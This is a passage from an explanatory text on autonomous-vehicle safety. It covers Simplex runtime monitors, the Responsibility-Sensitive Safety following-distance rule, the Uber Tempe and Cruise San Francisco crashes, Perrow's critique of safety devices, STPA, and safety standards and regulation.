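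Braking is not always a safe response. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safe controller rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that a safe controller doesn't need a proof of its own if the system checks the controller's commands while running.

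The 2022 study used simulated racing cars at one-tenth scale. Twenty times a second, the monitor computed everywhere the car could be during the next second if it followed the latest command. If any of those places overlapped with a wall, an obstacle or another car's expected position, the safe controller took over. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a vehicle unstable. The 2022 study dealt with this by switching back to the high-performance controller only after 1.5 seconds of consistently safe commands.

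The researchers tested three controllers in 12 settings, with five one-minute runs in each. The table gives the number of runs that ended in a collision, worked out from the published percentages.

| High-performance controller | Collisions without Simplex | Collisions with Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network that steers from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
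| Steers towards the widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Overall, Simplex reduced collisions from 81 to 22. The study reports an improvement for all three controllers, but its figures show that the last one crashed more often with Simplex. All ten of that controller's collisions with Simplex happened at the lowest speed, in two settings where it had never crashed without it. Other cars may have hit the vehicle from behind, because the safe controller drove at no more than 0.3 metres per second while they drove at 0.5.

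The researchers eliminated the remaining collisions by making the monitor look further ahead, but the safe controller then drove much more of the time. Allowing for errors in the monitor's model of the car also made the safe controller drive more. With no allowance, the high-performance controller drove 77 per cent of the time when the car had to estimate its own position. When the researchers allowed for errors of up to 45 per cent in the model's parameters, the high-performance controller drove less than 2 per cent of the time.

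In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues try to reduce this drawback by using several safe controllers, so that the monitor has to switch only when none of them could recover.

### A rule for following another car

A monitor also needs rules about other road users, who may do almost anything. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't guarantee that nobody will hit it. RSS therefore aims only to ensure that the car never causes a collision and can cope with reasonable mistakes by others.

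The simplest rule sets the gap to the car in front. Let *v*₁ be the speed of the rear car and *v*₂ the speed of the front one. The rear car takes a time *ρ* to respond, during which it may accelerate by up to *a*. It then brakes by at least *b*, while the front car brakes by at most *B*. The gap must be at least

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *v*₂² / 2*B*

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the furthest the rear car can travel before it stops, and the last is the shortest distance in which the front car can stop. If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake by at least *b* until it is large enough again. A car that always does this never hits the car in front, provided that car never brakes harder than *B* and never reverses.

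Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculate the gap for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour). The rear car responds in half a second and may accelerate by 0.3g, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. It can brake by at least 0.6g and the front car by at most 1g. The gap is then

12.5 + 0.4 + 59.5 − 31.9 = 40.5 metres

If the rear car can rely on braking at only 0.3g, the gap it needs grows to 100 metres. At 0.05g, as on ice, it needs 695 metres. Always allowing for ice would make the car useless on a dry road, but if it never did so, it could hit the car in front in winter.

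The value of *B* involves a similar choice. If it is too low, the front car may brake harder than the rule allows for, and if it is infinite, the rule treats every car ahead as able to stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose such values, since they determine what drivers may reasonably assume about one another.

Koopman and colleagues also found a problem with the formula itself. It compares where the two cars come to rest, but they can collide before then if the rear car has better brakes. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared after half a second at constant speed. The front car is travelling at 20 metres per second and immediately brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The formula requires a distance of 21.25 metres, but the rear car gains 23.5 metres on the front one before their speeds match,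 so they would collide. The original proof was valid, but it assumed that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one.

### Fewer conditions to foresee

Developers can avoid some worst cases by restricting the conditions in which a vehicle drives. The roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to drive itself are called its operational design domain. A company that keeps its cars off icy roads doesn't need a rule that works on ice, and one that limits them to 12 miles per hour can allow much shorter stopping distances.

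The restriction works only if the vehicle can detect when conditions no longer meet it. A road can be dry for miles and icy on a bridge. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the domain into many small ones, each with its own proven following distance. The car would switch to a more cautious domain when, for example, the temperature is near freezing and there is a bridge ahead. The proof would cover driving within each small domain, but tests would have to measure how often the car picks the wrong domain.

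A narrow domain also doesn't remove faults in the vehicle itself. Alice, for example, got stuck on a dry road, at low speed, in a test its team knew about in advance.

### How well do monitors work?

Some monitors try to predict collisions so that the vehicle can brake in time. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, compared four of them on the driving program Apollo in the CARLA simulator. They simulated cars cutting in on a motorway and an intersection where the car has no right of way. Two monitors used fixed rules, one based on the time left before a collision and the other on RSS. The third gave an alarm when the messages between Apollo's modules looked unusual. The fourth, the researchers' own, had learned from earlier simulated drives which messages tend to precede a collision.

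They set each monitor's threshold so that it would raise a false alarm in about 5 per cent of safe moments. The monitors made 20 judgements a second, so this meant about one false alarm per second of safe driving, on average. The table shows the number of drives in which a monitor gave at least one alarm, calculated from the published percentages.

| Monitor | Motorway: drives with a collision (25) | Motorway: safe drives (50) | Intersection: drives with a collision (99) | Intersection: safe drives (33) |
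|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0 | Not known | 99 | 33 |
| RSS | 3 | 7 | 32 | 8 |
| Unusual messages | 24 | 50 | 82 | 32 |
| The researchers' monitor | 25 | 42 | 98 | 26 |

The new monitor was clearly the best at telling dangerous moments from safe ones, and half of its warnings on the motorway came at least 4.2 seconds before the collision. But if the car had braked at every alarm, it would have braked unnecessarily in 42 of the 50 safe motorway drives. Requiring three alarms in a row before braking reduced this only to 39. RSS did badly partly because its designers intended it to limit a car's behaviour, not to forecast collisions.

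The false-alarm rate can also rise after developers set the threshold. In tests on robots that follow spoken or written instructions, *RESCUE* (2026) tuned one monitor to a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and then measured 26.5 per cent on new tasks.

Braking when a monitor raises an alarm can still prevent many collisions. *Dual Stress* (2026) reran 85 simulated collisions with full braking from the moment its monitor raised the alarm, and the vehicle avoided 82 of them. The researchers did not test braking at other moments, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the monitor's timing.

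Excessive caution doesn't necessarily prevent more collisions. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared two safeguards over about 7,200 simulated kilometres each. One, which assumed the worst about other cars, braked hard 687 times and had 66 collisions, partly because it ruled out lane changes that would have helped. The other, which had learned how well the main driving program avoided collisions by itself, braked hard 28 times and had 43 collisions.

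Monitors can also check whether the physical model behind a proof is right. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, built a monitor with two checks and proved that its machine code was correct. The first tested whether each command met the conditions of the proof. The second tested whether the car then moved as the model predicted, to within a tolerance. If either check failed, the car braked.

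In the AirSim simulator, the automatic controllers' commands failed the first check at most 4.7 per cent of the time. The second check failed between 4 and 66 per cent of the time, most often on wide bends at about 66 miles per hour, where the simple model fitted the car's motion poorly. The researchers recorded no safety violations. But whenever the second check failed, the proof no longer guaranteed that braking would keep the car safe, so on the fast course the car's safety depended mostly on braking that worked without that guarantee.

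### Tempe, 2018

Developers who worry about false alarms may program a vehicle to delay its response to an alarm. Uber did this in the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. The car, a converted Volvo, was travelling at about 44 miles per hour with a safety driver at the wheel.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructed what the software did.

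| Time before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | Detected her by laser and classified her as an unspecified, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | Classified her as unknown and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | Classified her as a bicycle again, directly in the car's path |
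| 0.2 s | Began to slow the car gently and sounded an alarm |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore repeatedly treated her as stationary, or as moving along the next lane, when she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not considered people crossing away from a crosswalk.

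When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second to check that the danger was real. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, it slowed the car only gently and relied on the safety driver, who was looking at her phone. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

The car failed to stop mainly because its software kept discarding her path, which lost most of the time available for braking, and not because of the delay. When the radar first detected her, the car was about 110 metres away and needed only about 28 metres to brake to a stop. Uber had capped the car's deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which deceleration could increase at 5 metres per second cubed. If the car had started braking within these limits 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her at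 about 34 miles per hour, compared with the actual 39. If full braking had been available instantly, it would have hit her at about 15.

The board named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. Uber later removed the delay, changed the software to keep an object's recorded path when its classification changed, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system active, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

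### San Francisco, 2023

Five years later, a car injured someone by following a safety rule. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her at about 19 miles per hour, and she ended up beneath it. The car stopped, then tried to pull over, as the rule required, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

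Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2024), which includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to move out of traffic after such a collision, because a car stopped in a lane can cause another crash. A side camera showed the woman's legs, but the software did not track her. The car finally stopped because one of its wheels was turning abnormally, which the software classified as a mechanical fault.

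Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that the cars would stay where they were after such a collision. The company estimated that a similar accident with the old software might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so test driving would have been very unlikely to reveal the problem. Alice's obstacle avoidance had done harm in much the same way, by stopping the van where it was unsafe to stop.

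### Do safety devices make a system more dangerous?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in ways that operators can't follow and in which a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Adding a safety device may make such a system more dangerous, because the device is one more part that can interact with the others. One of his examples is the Fermi reactor near Detroit. In 1966 a piece of metal that its designers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

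Alice's 48 programs form 1,128 pairs, and one more program would add another 48, which seems to support him. But a monitor doesn't have to communicate with every program. In a Simplex design, it can sit between the controllers and the brakes and read only a few sensors. This is partly why the monitor's designers want it to be simple.

Other researchers replied that some organisations run complex, dangerous systems with very few accidents. Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and attributed their record to training, spare capacity and a habit of reporting mistakes. Scott Sagan then examined the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many near-accidents, some involving warning systems and other safeguards, and concluded that Perrow's view fitted the evidence better.

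Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that designers don't have to accept the complexity Perrow describes. They can remove connections between parts, or eliminate a hazard instead of adding a device to guard against it.

Perrow's argument also doesn't settle whether a particular device prevents more harm than it causes. In the racing experiment, Simplex caused ten collisions in two settings, but there were 59 fewer collisions overall. Volvo's emergency braking would probably have saved Herzberg. The Cruise accident is a good reason to analyse a safety rule as carefully as any other module, but it doesn't show that the car would have been safer without a rule for what to do after a collision.

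### Starting from the harm

Many engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, to find such interactions before an accident. They first list the harms they want to prevent and draw a diagram of the system, including its people, that shows who or what controls each part. Then they ask when each command in the diagram would be dangerous. A controller can create danger by not giving a command, giving it in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, or stopping it too late or too soon.

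Here are possible answers for the command to pull over after a collision:

| How the command could go wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The software doesn't give it | The car stays on a railway crossing after a minor bump |
| The software gives it in the wrong circumstances | The car moves while a person is beneath it |
| The software gives it at the wrong time | The car moves before it has finished checking its surroundings |
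| The car stops following it too soon | The car comes to rest across a cycle lane |

The second row describes an unsafe control action. Engineers turn it into a requirement, such as "after a collision, the car must not move until it has established that nobody is beneath it or touching it". They then look for ways the software could break the requirement. It might classify the collision wrongly, lose track of a person too close for the sensors to detect, or treat a lack of detections as evidence that the road is clear. Each of these failures has a possible remedy, such as a sensor under the car or a rule to wait for a remote worker.

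An engineer could do all this without imagining that another driver would throw someone in front of the car, which is the method's main advantage over a list of accident scenarios. It would also have led engineers to question Uber's one-second delay, since a braking command that comes too late belongs in the third row. But the first two rows conflict with each other, and the method doesn't determine how long a car should wait on a railway crossing. It also doesn't estimate how likely each problem is, and analysts can still overlook a command or a reason why it would be dangerous.

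### Standards and safety cases

The older car safety standard, ISO 26262, concerns faults in electronics and software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues pointed out that a car could meet it and still crash into everything because of a bad decision. ISO 21448, published in its full form in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a sensor that performs poorly in fog. Koopman and colleagues explain that an early draft divided situations into four groups by whether they were safe and whether developers knew about them. Developers should shrink the known unsafe group and search for unsafe situations they don't yet know about, but they can't tell from the standard when they have found them all.

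UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, calls for developers to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim might be that a driverless taxi is acceptably safe in one city. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the car never moves after a collision while someone is beneath it, and each would have its own proofs, tests or driving records. The standard lists topics the argument must cover, but it doesn't prescribe particular tests or set a maximum crash rate. Developers also have to monitor the vehicle in use and revise the argument when its assumptions turn out to be false.

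A safety case brings together evidence that would be weak on its own, and makes it easier for an outsider to find an unsupported assumption. But the people who write one usually want to reach a particular conclusion. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger. They had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

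Legal requirements in 2026 differ greatly between countries. In the European Union, a 2022 regulation requires manufacturers to obtain approval before selling a fully automated vehicle. The authorities examine the manufacturer's hazard analysis, test results and safety management, and the manufacturer must report serious incidents afterwards. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but the government plans to bring the full system into effect only in the second half of 2027.

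In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal standards, most of which concern equipment such as brakes and lights, not driving decisions. Companies have to report certain crashes, and the federal regulator can investigate and seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. States can add their own conditions. California, for example, requires a permit for driverless cars, and it suspended Cruise's permit three weeks after the accident in San Francisco.
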